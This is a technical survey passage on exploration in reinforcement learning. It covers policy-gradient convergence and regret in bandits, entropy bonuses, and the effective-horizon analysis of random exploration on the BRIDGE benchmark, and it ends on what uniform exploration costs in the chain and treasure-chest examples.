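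Chung and colleagues prove that in a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed negative baseline, the agent has a nonzero probability of converging to the worse arm at any step size. In simulations with 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse arm. For a three-armed bandit, they prove that an agent using the minimum-variance baseline can permanently fail to reach the best arm, while a different baseline with higher variance guarantees that it does reach it.

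*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency with the *committal rate*. If an algorithm samples the same action at every step t, its committal rate is the largest α for which t^α times the probability of all other actions stays bounded. The rate is 1 for the plain gradient with positive rewards, as in the 1/(1.4t) above, and infinite for the natural gradient without a baseline. Using the policy's expected reward as the baseline restores the natural gradient's convergence to the best policy.

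Another remedy is to separate the exploration policy from the learned one. Chung and colleagues use a second policy to choose the arms, then reweight each update to correct for the difference (*importance sampling*). If the second policy gives every arm at least probability ε_t at step t, and t × ε_t² grows without limit, the natural gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline. A fixed ε meets this condition. The schedule ε = c/t, which decays slowly enough for Sarsa, does not, but the natural gradient might still converge under it because the condition is not known to be necessary.

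Another experiment used a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 near the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Agents with low baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck. Those with the lowest baseline ended up reaching no goal. Agents with high baselines earned more but had not fully settled on the best route. All the agents used the natural gradient and exact Q-values, so errors in a critic cannot explain their failures.

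### Exact gradients and the starting distribution

Most of the early theory removed luck by assuming the agent knows the exact gradient. As Mei and colleagues recount, Agarwal and co-authors proved that softmax policy gradient then converges to the best policy, even when the problem has many states. Mei and co-authors showed in 2020 that the loss remaining after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t, with a constant that depends on the problem and on where the agent starts. That constant can be very large, for the reason given in the table of recovery times.

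With several states there is a further condition. The average update for action a in state s is proportional to

d(s) × π(a | s) × [ Q(s, a) − average Q-value in s ],

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the current policy spends in s. If the agent hardly ever reaches a state, it hardly learns there, however much is at stake. The guarantee from Agarwal and co-authors therefore requires training to start in every state with some positive probability. How good this coverage is can be expressed as a *distribution mismatch coefficient*, which measures how much more often the best policy visits a state than training starts there.

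Good coverage solves the problem of a small d(s), but not of a small π(a | s). Suppose that in state A the agent either takes a safe reward of 0.5 or moves on to state B, where one action pays 1 and the other 0. Half of all episodes start in each state. At first the agent picks the good action in B only 1% of the time, so moving on has a lower expected reward than the safe option, and the exact gradient reduces its probability. When the agent has learned to pick the good action in B half the time, its probability of moving on from A has fallen from 50% to between 2% and 3%, and has to recover. In a longer chain, these delays can compound.

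Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove how bad this can get. They construct problems with |S| states in which the number of steps is at least

(1/η) × |S|^(2^Ω(1/(1 − γ))),

where Ω means "at least some constant times". The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter under discounting. The gradients are exact, the initial policy is benign, and the starting distribution covers the states reasonably well, so neither sampling noise nor poor coverage is to blame.

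### Proofs that sampled updates succeed

Several methods, including the natural gradient, are faster than the plain gradient when the gradient is exact. Mei and co-authors found in 2021 that these methods can draw one arm forever when they learn from their own samples. By contrast, Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved in 2023 that the plain update, with a constant learning rate, converges to the best arm with probability 1. The noise in its updates shrinks on its own as the policy approaches certainty, because the factors 1 − p and p that multiply the reward also multiply its random variation.

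Their proof needs a very small learning rate, at most Δ²/(40K^1.5 R³), where Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms, K is the number of arms and rewards lie between −R and R. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Small steps no more*, removed this limit and proved convergence for *any* constant learning rate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. With probability 1, the agent draws an arm infinitely often exactly when that arm's probabilities over time add up to infinity.
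2. Suppose the agent drew only one arm from some point on. The probabilities of all the others would then have a finite sum. Every later update is proportional to those probabilities, so all the parameters would stay finite. But with finite parameters every arm keeps a probability above some fixed level, and the agent would go on drawing it, which is a contradiction.
3. So the agent draws at least two arms infinitely often. The policy's average reward eventually lies above that of the worst of them, whose parameter therefore sinks. A further contradiction rules out that the best arm is missing from the group, and the inferior arms drop out one after another.

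The second step fails for the natural gradient, because dividing by π(a) keeps the updates from fading. The proof also assumes a bandit with finitely many arms, bounded rewards and no two arms with the same average reward. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the result would still hold with ties, but does not extend it to problems with several states. The result therefore does not conflict with Li and colleagues' lower bound on how long learning takes in problems with many states.

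The paper's experiments show that a guarantee about the limit does not ensure good performance after a million steps. On a four-armed bandit, where the 2023 proof would have required a learning rate below 0.00007, the researchers tried rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1000, with ten runs of a million steps each. All runs succeeded at 1 and 10. One run at 100 and three at 1000 were still far from the best reward at the end, although the successful runs at these rates finished closer to it than those at lower rates. The paper leaves open why large rates cause longer plateaus. In the two-armed example above, they do so because one early draw can reduce the probability of choosing the better arm to almost zero.

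### How large a step is safe

Researchers measure the effect of such delays by *regret*, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with always choosing the best arm. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold in the learning rate for problems with two arms. If the learning rate is slightly below the gap Δ, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps T. Above the threshold, regret grows like a power of T on some problems.

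Baudry and colleagues' hard case has one arm that always pays 0 and another that pays +1 or −1 at random, with an average of Δ. If the better arm starts with a streak of −1s, the agent nearly stops drawing it and has few chances to correct the mistake. For Δ = 0.3, the theorems guarantee logarithmic regret at a learning rate of η = 0.25, but at η = 1 regret grows roughly like T^0.69 or faster. In their simulations, most runs either converged well or kept neglecting the best arm until the end. An agent that does not know Δ can set η to √(log T / T), which keeps regret within about √(T log T).

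They also report a possible flaw in Mei and colleagues' regret proof and repair it for two arms. The flaw would affect the result on the speed of learning, but not the later proof of convergence at any constant learning rate.

With more than two arms, the average update can raise a worse arm's parameter more than the best arm's. For example, chance may have brought the probabilities in the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The policy's average reward is then 0.31. Each arm's parameter changes on average by η times the arm's probability times the difference between its reward and 0.31. The best arm's parameter therefore rises by 0.1 × 0.69 × η = 0.069η, and the second-best's by 0.3 × 0.39 × η = 0.117η. The second-best arm's lead over the best grows even without more bad luck, which cannot happen with two arms.

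*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a lower bound on regret for a bandit with two nearly equal good arms and many bad ones. While the bad arms lose probability, the policy comes to favour one of the good arms more or less at random, unless the learning rate η is tiny. If it favours the slightly worse one, the agent then faces a two-armed bandit with very little probability on the best arm. Regret is linear in the number of steps over a very long horizon unless η is at most of order Δ², where Δ is the gap between the good arms' mean rewards. For a gap of 0.01, that is a learning rate of order 0.0001. The proof treats time as continuous, and Lattimore believes the effect needs more than three arms.

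A companion note, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves a similar safety result for ordinary discrete steps. Regret is at most of order K log(K) log(T)/η if the learning rate η is below Δ²/(120 D log(TK)), where Δ is now the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is the gap between the best and the worst. Lattimore himself calls the condition disappointing. The theorem is hard to use for choosing a learning rate because the rate has to shrink with the square of a gap that the agent does not know.

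Two more papers extend the convergence results. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves convergence at any constant learning rate for bandits whose arms share parameters, under conditions on the arms' features. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves convergence in continuous time at any constant learning rate, and logarithmic regret when the rate is at most of order one over the number of arms. Both papers still concern a single decision. These theorems do not guarantee that a plain policy gradient becomes reward-maximising in any practical length of time for agents that make many decisions in sequence and learn from their own samples.

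### Two effects of an entropy bonus

A common way to stop a policy from committing too early is to pay it for staying random. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and an entropy bonus adds τ times the entropy to the objective. On the two-armed bandit the average change in θ₁ becomes

η × p(1 − p) × [ 0.3 − τ log( p/(1 − p) ) ].

At p = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the bracket is 0.76 instead of 0.3, so the neglected arm recovers about two and a half times as fast. Recovery from a very low probability is still slow because the factor p(1 − p) remains. The bonus also changes the policy the agent converges to. With τ = 0.1, the bracket is zero at p = 0.95, so even with unlimited training the agent draws the worse arm 5% of the time. With τ = 0.5, it does so 35% of the time.

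*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves that policy gradient with an entropy bonus converges fast, but to the policy that maximises reward plus the bonus rather than reward alone. Its lower bound on the size of the gradient depends on both the bonus's weight, τ, and how widely the policy still spreads its probability across actions.

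The bonus thus changes the objective. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) separates this effect from the bonus's effect on the gradient estimates that the agent computes from its samples. The paper compares a bonus for random actions, as above, with one for visiting a wide range of states.

Their example of the first effect is a car in a valley with two floors. The car starts on the higher floor, and the best policy drives it over a peak to the lower one, where the rewards are larger. The policy has two parameters, so one can map the whole objective. Without a bonus there are two maxima, with returns of 71.8 and 62.2, and gradient ascent can stop at either. A large enough bonus removes the inferior maximum, but it can also shift the remaining one:

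| Bonus and weight | Return of the policy at the highest maximum | Return at the other maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| States, 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| States, 0.1 | 71.7 | none |
| States, 1 | 68.6 | none |
| Actions, 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Actions, 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Actions, 0.5 | 64.1 | none |

The state bonus at a weight of 0.1 removes the inferior maximum with almost no loss of return. The action bonus removes it only at a weight where the best available policy earns 64.1, barely more than the inferior maximum itself. A bonus that never moves the optimum in any environment would avoid this loss but could not remove inferior maxima, because by a 1999 theorem of Ng and co-authors, as Bolland and colleagues state it, such a bonus leaves the objective equal to the return. The state bonus worked well here partly because the researchers could estimate, separately for every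 policy, how often the car visits each position, which would be impractical in larger problems.

The second effect appears in a corridor of 15 tiles with a reward of 100 at the far end. Each move fails with probability 0.7, and the policy has one parameter, the probability of going right. The return has no false maximum to smooth away, but each update uses only 8 histories of 100 steps. If the agent goes left and right equally often, a history reaches the end about 1.7% of the time, so roughly 87% of updates contain no reward and give an estimated gradient of exactly zero. If it goes right one time in five, practically all updates contain no reward, and the agent appears to have reached an optimum because the estimated gradient is zero.

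With a bonus, an update can be non-zero even when the agent has found no reward. If the agent mostly goes left, an action bonus pushes its policy towards an even mix of left and right. Bolland and colleagues therefore propose judging a bonus partly by the policy it would lead to on its own. Sampled updates should have a good chance of increasing the real return between that policy and the one that maximises the full objective. Otherwise the agent may settle near the policy that collects the most bonus.

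## When random exploration is enough to find the best policy

Q-learning with a table finds the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a plain policy gradient finds the best arm of a bandit if it trains for long enough. Neither result guarantees that training will finish in a practical amount of time, and *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that epsilon-greedy exploration can need exponentially many samples. Yet many well-known agents explored almost entirely through random moves and still learned to play well. One explanation is that random exploration maximises reward on average, which can mean three different things.

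Except in trivial cases, an agent that moves at random does not earn the most reward, so the claim is usually false if taken literally. Random play earns the average of the actions' values, which equals the maximum only if every action is worth the same. At the junction with two corridors, a robot that always flips a coin earns (387.4 + 1)/2, or about 194 per episode, which is about half of what it would get by always going right.

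"Enough" can also mean that training runs with random exploration reach the best policy on average. But the average may not show that some runs settled on a worse policy, as some policy-gradient runs do.

Saying that random exploration is enough can also mean that the data from random play are enough to work out the best policy, even though random play itself earns little reward. Whether this is true depends on the environment, and researchers have tested it in many environments.

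### Improving on random play by one step

Let Q¹(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then choosing every later action uniformly at random. An agent can estimate these values by playing randomly and averaging the returns that follow each action. Suppose it then switches to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q¹ in each state.

The greedy policy earns at least as much as random play from every state, because it replaces each random move with an action worth at least the average of those available. Textbooks call this a step of *policy improvement*. The same reasoning applies to switching off exploration in an exploration-conscious policy.

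At the junction, one step is enough. Q¹ is 387.4 for right and 1 for left, because the robot has no further choices to make in the hallway. In general, though, the new policy is only guaranteed to be no worse than random play. Q¹ assumes that the agent keeps moving at random, so an action can have a low value just because it works well only if the agent chooses well afterwards.

Suppose option B always pays 1. Option A leads to two further choices with four actions each, and pays 10 only if the agent gets both right. Under random play,

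Q¹(A) = 1/4 × 1/4 × 10 = 0.625 and Q¹(B) = 1.

The greedy policy therefore picks B and misses a reward of 10. More random episodes do not help, because 0.625 is the correct value of A for an agent that plays randomly after choosing A.

Looking one step further ahead does help. Define

Q²(s, a) = R(s, a) + max_b Q¹(s′, b),

where s′ is the state that follows. This is the value of an action if the agent makes the best choice at the next step and plays randomly only after that. Option A is now worth 1/4 × 10 = 2.5, so the greedy policy picks A. It also gets both later choices right, because every wrong action there is worth 0. Applying the same formula to Q² gives Q³, and so on. The number k in Qᵏ is the depth of the lookahead, with k = 1 meaning that everything after the current action is random.

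The random episodes already contain the data needed to find A. One in 16 of those that begin with A gives a reward of 10, and a Q-learning agent trained on enough of them would learn to value A at 10. The failure in this example comes from the shortcut of acting greedily on Q¹.

Sometimes the lookahead has to cover the whole episode. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) construct such a case for any episode length. One opening move gives a reward of 3/4 immediately, while another leads to a reward of 1 only if a single correct sequence of moves follows. If even one move in that sequence remains random, the expected value of the larger reward is at most 1/2. The cliff path from the Sarsa example has the same problem. Under random play its expected value is 110 × 0.75⁵ − 100, or about −73.9, compared with 6 for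 the detour. With one random step left, it is still −17.5.

### How common the shortcut is

To find out how often the greedy policy on Q¹ is the best policy, one needs exact Q-values, and for many benchmark games nobody knew even the number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program that tried every action in every reachable state and recorded the result. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains complete tables for 155 environments:

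- 67 come from Atari games;
- 55 are levels from Procgen, a benchmark of games with computer-generated levels;
- 33 are from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with doors, keys and goals.

All of them are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. They have 3 to 18 actions, episodes of 10 to 200 steps, and between tens and tens of millions of states.

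In 104 of the 155 environments, acting greedily on Q¹ is optimal. The researchers also trained PPO on each environment for up to five million steps and checked whether it found a reward-maximising policy:

| | PPO finds the best policy | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Acting greedily on Q¹ is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Acting greedily on Q¹ is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments where the shortcut works and 29% of those where it doesn't. In the 15 environments that PPO solved even though the shortcut doesn't work, a few steps of lookahead were enough to find the best policy.

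The total of 104 includes all 33 MiniGrid environments, where the result follows from the rewards. The agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. An action has a positive value under random play exactly when the goal can still be reached, and any such action is optimal because the score does not depend on speed. Outside MiniGrid, the shortcut works in 71 of 122 environments (58%), although no theorem guarantees that it will work in these games.

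Even where acting greedily on Q¹ is optimal, learning can be slow. The right action's Q¹ value may be only slightly higher than the others, so an agent that estimates Q¹ from samples needs a huge number of episodes to identify that action. BRIDGE includes the first 15 steps of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to explore. Acting greedily on Q¹ is optimal in those steps, but the calculated upper limit on the number of steps needed to learn it from random play is over four trillion. A useful measure of difficulty therefore has to include both the depth of the lookahead and the number of samples.

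### The greedy-over-random algorithm

Laidlaw and colleagues derive such a measure from a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, the lookahead depth k and a number of episodes m, and it works out the best actions one at a time:

1. List every possible sequence of k actions from the starting state.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that begin with it and continue with random moves to the end.
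3. Average the m returns for each sequence. Find the sequence with the highest average, and keep only its first action.
4. Move on to the next step. Every new episode begins with the actions already chosen, and the procedure repeats until there is an action for each of the T steps.

In a deterministic environment, the resulting list of actions is a complete policy. In the example with options A and B, GORP with k = 1 converges on the wrong option, picking B more reliably as m increases. With k = 2 and enough episodes, it picks A.

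GORP explores randomly only after the actions it has already chosen. Once it has chosen the first ten, every later episode repeats them, and the random moves begin at step eleven. This matters a great deal in long tasks. If each step has three actions and only one is right, purely random play gets the first ten steps right about once in 59,000 episodes, whereas GORP, once it has learned them, gets them right every time. So the algorithm tests whether random play is good enough to judge the next action when the agent has already learned the earlier ones.

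### The effective horizon

GORP makes T decisions, tries Aᵏ sequences for each (with A actions available), and plays m episodes of T steps per sequence. That comes to T²Aᵏm steps in total. Let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy at depth k. The *effective horizon* H is the smallest value, over all depths k, of

k + log_A(m_k).

GORP then needs T² × A^H steps. For example, with three actions, a depth of 1 and 81 episodes per action, the effective horizon H is 1 + log₃ 81 = 5. Trying every possible sequence of T actions would take a number of steps proportional to A^T, so random exploration is efficient when H is much smaller than T.

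How many episodes GORP needs depends on how clearly the best action stands out. If all rewards are non-negative, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, it is enough for m to be about

Qᵏ(s, a) × V*(s) / Δ²

at the worst point along an optimal path. Here V*(s) is the best possible return from state s, and Δ is the gap between the highest value of Qᵏ in that state and the next highest. Halving the gap makes the number of episodes four times as large.

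Three examples with the same episode length show what this implies:

- If only one sequence of T actions earns anything, Q¹ and the gap are both 1/A^(T−1) at the first step. The effective horizon is about T, and random exploration is no better than trying everything.
- If each correct action pays 1 until the first mistake, the gap is at least 1 and m is roughly proportional to T. The effective horizon is then about 1 + log_A T, which hardly grows with the length of the episode.
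- If the agent receives those same payments only at the end of the episode, the effective horizon stays the same, because GORP compares total returns and the timing doesn't affect them.

A lack of partial credit therefore makes exploration hard. A long delay before the reward does not hinder GORP if better play still earns more on average when followed by random moves.

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road using three actions. Trying every sequence of actions for the first 50 steps would take about 10²⁵ steps. By the theorem, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which corresponds to about 180 million steps. A tighter calculation lowers this to 8.1, or about 18 million steps. PPO and DQN, the neural-network form of Q-learning, each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The tighter estimate is therefore far closer to practice than 10²⁵, but still at least twelve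 times too high.

GORP trains one step at a time, unlike real agents, so Laidlaw and colleagues also analyse two variants closer to practice. One uses a policy-gradient estimate, like PPO, and the other fits Q-values to data, like DQN. Similar limits hold for both, with an added factor for how much less often the exploration policy takes its least likely action than a uniform draw would. If the rarest action has a tenth of its uniform probability, the policy-gradient version may need ten times as many steps.

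### Predicting which environments agents can solve

The researchers compared the effective horizon with four other measures of difficulty. For each measure, they calculated how many steps an agent should need, then compared this with the number that PPO and DQN actually took. The worst-case measure assumes the agent must try half of all action sequences. The covering length is the number of random episodes needed to visit every state and action. The planning window covers a fixed number of steps ahead, as GORP does, but leaves out all later rewards. The last measure is a limit on the number of steps needed by algorithms that deliberately seek out untried actions.

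| Measure | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO | Typical error for DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ times | 6 × 10¹⁰ times |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 million times | 4 million times |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 times | 80,000 times |
| Seeking untried actions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 times | 31 times |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 times | 67 times |

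The correlations compare rankings and include only environments that the agent solved. PPO's training times have a correlation of 0.77 with DQN's, so the effective horizon predicts each algorithm's training times about as well as the other algorithm's training times do. The limit for agents that seek out untried actions is closer in size to the actual training times but ranks the environments poorly.

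The effective horizon also predicts whether an agent will succeed at all. With the best cut-off value, its predictions were right in 86% of cases for both PPO and DQN. Always predicting success would be right in 61% of cases for PPO, which solved 95 of the 155 environments, and in 75% for DQN, which solved 117.

### Changing the rewards or the starting policy

A measure of exploration difficulty should change when an engineer makes the task easier to explore. One way to do this is *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments, with extra rewards for moving towards the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change.

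The paper describes the effective horizon's predictions of shaping's effect as accurate, but their correlation with the actual effect was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did better for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon's prediction of the size of the change was typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Measures that do not depend on rewards predict no change, and they were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. So in most of these environments, shaping changed the training time by less than a factor of two, and the effective horizon overstated its effect. The comparison covers only environments that the agent could solve both with and without shaping, so it leaves out any that shaping made solvable.

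Starting from a policy that already has some skill also makes exploration easier. In the example with options A and B, suppose the starting policy gets each of the later choices right half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Then A is worth 1/2 × 1/2 × 10 = 2.5 without any lookahead, and the greedy policy picks it immediately.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in 82 environments. For the Atari games, they trained the starting policies to imitate human players, and for Procgen, they trained them on 500 other levels. They then recalculated the effective horizon with the pretrained policy in place of random moves, and report that the new values accurately predicted how PPO's training time changed. Covering length gave very inaccurate predictions, and the remaining measures do not depend on the starting policy.

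### Limits of the evidence

The need for lookahead can grow quickly as episodes get longer. BRIDGE contains several versions of some Atari games, cut off after different numbers of steps. Each step lasts half a second, so 200 steps are 100 seconds of play. This is the smallest lookahead depth at which acting greedily is optimal:

| Game | 20 steps | 50 steps | 70 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
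| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 39 | 3 |
| Breakout | 1 | 3 | 40 | 74 | 105 |
| Pong | 1 | 13 | 20 | 42 | (not in BRIDGE) |

Most of the Atari environments last only 10 or 20 steps, so the shortcut may look more common than it would be in full-length games. The 155 environments are also not independent, since 28 of the 67 Atari entries are versions of four games.

The researchers could not calculate the effective horizon for full-length games, so they compared scores instead. They ran GORP, with no lookahead beyond the current action, on deterministic versions of seven Atari games lasting up to 30 minutes. It did better than both PPO and DQN in two games, and better than one of them in three more. This suggests that random play remains informative in long games, but GORP may still have scored well below the best possible.

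Pong also shows that the effective horizon doesn't account for generalisation. In the 30-step version, the effective horizon predicts that learning takes about 5 billion steps. GORP needed over 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO and DQN's faster learning to their neural networks, which can hit the ball again in the next rally after learning to do it once, whereas GORP has to work out each step separately.

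Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment, so engineers cannot use it to decide in advance whether random exploration will work on a new problem. The measure also applies only to tasks with a finite list of actions, which excludes many robotics tasks.

Finally, for PPO and DQN, the study reports the median training time over five runs in each environment, using the better of two settings. PPO can therefore count as having solved an environment even if two of its five runs failed. The study tests whether random exploration usually leads to the best policy, so a success in its tables does not mean that every run found it.

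### When outcomes are uncertain

GORP must be able to return to exactly the same state repeatedly, which is usually impossible when chance affects the outcome. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to such cases in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They modified the BRIDGE environments so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. In more than half of these environments, acting greedily on Q¹ gets at least 95% of the best possible return, counting the lowest possible return as zero.

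The SQIRL algorithm collects episodes in which the agent follows its learned policy for the first steps and acts randomly after that, then trains a neural network to predict the return from each state and action. Because the network gives similar predictions for similar states, SQIRL can learn without visiting any state twice. For a deeper lookahead, it trains further networks on targets that include the highest predicted value at the next step, as in the formula for Q². It then fixes the policy for the first random step and repeats the process for the next step.

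The effective horizon needs a new definition here, because the old one refers to GORP. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is the smallest value, over all depths k at which acting greedily on Qᵏ is optimal, of

k + log_A(1/Δ_k²),

where Δ_k is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best in any state. With four actions, a depth of 1 and a gap of 1/16, this gives 1 + log₄ 256 = 5. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the number of steps SQIRL needs grows exponentially only with this horizon, as long as the network predicts well on situations like those in its training data.

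In five million steps, the algorithms solved these numbers of the 155 environments:

| Algorithm | Environments solved |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and none of those that both failed to solve. Its training times correlated more strongly with PPO's (0.83) and DQN's (0.56) than PPO's and DQN's did with each other (0.48). It scored higher than both in three of six full-length Atari games and lower than both in two.

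This is good evidence that the same environments are easy for SQIRL and the standard algorithms, but weaker evidence that the algorithms succeed for the same reason. The researchers searched for the best k and m in each environment but adjusted PPO and DQN only slightly, which favours SQIRL. Even so, SQIRL failed in at least 27 environments that PPO solved. PPO may have succeeded in these because its exploration improves as its policy does, at every step of the episode, but the experiments do not test this.

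Both papers are from 2023, and the standard algorithms they tested, DQN (2015) and PPO (2017), are older. The papers help explain why those algorithms worked on the benchmarks of the time, but their figures may not hold for newer agents or much longer tasks.

### When random play visits everything

An older approach relies on coverage. If random play visits every state and tries every action there within a reasonable time, Q-learning can find the best policy from those data, however misleading Q¹ is. In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) study an agent that moves uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps and then acts greedily on its Q-learning estimates. They measure the time the agent needs by the covering length L, the number of steps after which random play has tried every action in every state with probability at least 1/2, wherever it starts.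 Even-Dar and Mansour had already proved that the training time of Q-learning is at most a polynomial in L and a few other quantities.

Whether L is small depends on how a random walk moves through the environment. Liu and Brunskill prove that

L ≤ 8A ln(4SA) × [ 2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1 ] × Σ 1/φ(s),

where S is the number of states, φ(s) is the share of time that a very long random walk spends in state s, and φ_min is the smallest of these shares. The sum runs over all states. The number λ, which comes from the matrix describing the walk, is small when there is a bottleneck, such as a single narrow door between two large rooms. Random exploration is therefore efficient if no state is very rare and no bottleneck is very tight.

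An environment satisfies the condition on rare states if its actions are *locally symmetric*, meaning that every action leading from one state to another has a matching action that leads back with the same probability. Most grid worlds have this property, because a step to the left undoes a step to the right. A robot that wanders at random along a corridor of 100 squares takes about 10,000 steps on average from one end to the other. This is slow compared with the direct route of 99 steps, but the time grows only with the square of the corridor's length.

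Random exploration can be slow even when some policy could reach every state quickly. Liu and Brunskill describe a chain of states that a suitable policy can cross in a number of steps proportional to its length, while a random walk needs exponentially many. They also describe easier cases, in which all actions have similar effects or every state connects directly to many others. In some problems the agent doesn't need to explore deliberately. Liu and Brunskill cite a 2017 proof by Bastani and co-authors for a two-armed bandit in which the agent sees some information about the situation before each choice. If the situations vary enough, an agent that always takes the arm it currently rates best achieves the lowest possible rate of regret, because the variation makes it try both arms.

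Covering length does not depend on the rewards, so an agent with full coverage has enough data to find the best policy for any reward rule. An agent usually needs far less data to learn a single task. In the 50-step version of Freeway, the calculated limit on the covering length is about 6 × 10²¹ episodes, but PPO learned the best policy in under 1.5 million steps.

The two approaches also differ on Pong. Liu and Brunskill suggest that epsilon-greedy agents do well at Pong because its actions are approximately locally symmetric. They describe the game only by the angle at which the ball last reached the agent's paddle, ignoring the ball's speed and the edges of the screen, and they assume the opponent always responds to a given angle in the same way. For the actual 50-step game, Laidlaw and colleagues' limits imply a covering length of more than 10²¹ episodes. Random play may cover the simplified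 game quickly, but an agent that learns from the screen would still have to discover that simplification.

### Exploring around a policy that keeps changing

An epsilon-greedy agent makes its random moves while following a policy that changes during training, so the value of its exploration depends on what it has already learned. Dann and co-authors proposed a measure for this situation in 2022, the *myopic exploration gap*. As Laidlaw and colleagues define it, the gap for the current policy π is the largest possible value of

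( J(π′) − J(π) ) / √c

over all alternative policies π′. J is the expected return. The number c is at least 1, and large enough that the agent, exploring around π, reaches every state and action at least 1/c times as often as π′ does, and as π does without exploring. The gap is large if there is a much better policy that the agent's random moves already come close to. The guaranteed training time grows with 1/gap².

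An agent that currently prefers option B and explores with ε = 0.1 chooses A in 5% of episodes. If it prefers the right actions in the two later choices, it completes the sequence in 0.05 × 0.925² of episodes, or about 4%, so c is about 23. If it prefers wrong actions there, it completes the sequence in 0.05 × 0.025² of episodes, or about 0.003%, so c is 32,000. The same environment with the same ε can therefore be easy or hard to explore, depending on what the agent has learned about the branch it rarely takes.

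Laidlaw and colleagues argue that guarantees based on this gap are often too pessimistic to be useful. In their example, an agent earns a total of T by going left at each of T steps, while going right at every step earns T − 1. An agent that had settled on going right would have to change all its moves at once to do better, so c grows to A^T and the guarantee is no better than trying every sequence. But GORP has an effective horizon of 1 in this environment, so it can find the left-hand route with a single episode per action. The guarantee is much weaker because it must cover the case where the agent settles on the right-hand route at some point in training, however unlikely that is.

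They left the measure out of their experiments, partly because it is hard to calculate for a given environment. It is therefore unknown how well the measure predicts real training times in BRIDGE. Their example shows that the guarantee can be very loose for an agent that starts from random play, but the difficulty it describes may be real for an agent that has already settled on the right-hand route.

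## What uniform exploration costs

Random exploration was enough for many of the games in BRIDGE. In other environments, an agent that ignores what it already knows when picking actions can take impractically long to learn. Even an agent that learns quickly loses reward if it keeps making random moves, and in a dangerous environment those moves will eventually do damage it can't undo.

### Time: the chain and the treasure chest

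In a task made of a chain of N steps, the agent chooses between two actions at each step. One action leads to the next step, the other ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward only at the end of the chain. An agent choosing uniformly at random completes the chain with probability 2⁻ᴺ. For 10 steps that is one episode in 1,024, and for 50 steps about one in 10¹⁵. At a million episodes per second, the average wait for the first reward would be about 36 years for 50 steps and 36,500 years for 60.

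The wait is so long because random play doesn't use what earlier episodes revealed. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a treasure hunt on an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. It can open a chest in the bottom right corner only if it moves right at every step. The chest is equally likely to contain a treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of −1. Each move right along the way gives a reward of −0.01/N. The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from cell to cell.

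An agent that remembers what each button did can press the correct one wherever it knows it, and guess elsewhere. A wrong guess is as informative as a correct one, because it shows that the other button means "right". Each failed episode therefore teaches the agent about at least one more cell on the route. For N = 50, it needs about 26 episodes on average and about 50 at most, while random play needs about 10¹⁵. (The paper calls this figure "over a quintillion", but 2⁵⁰ is about a quadrillion.)

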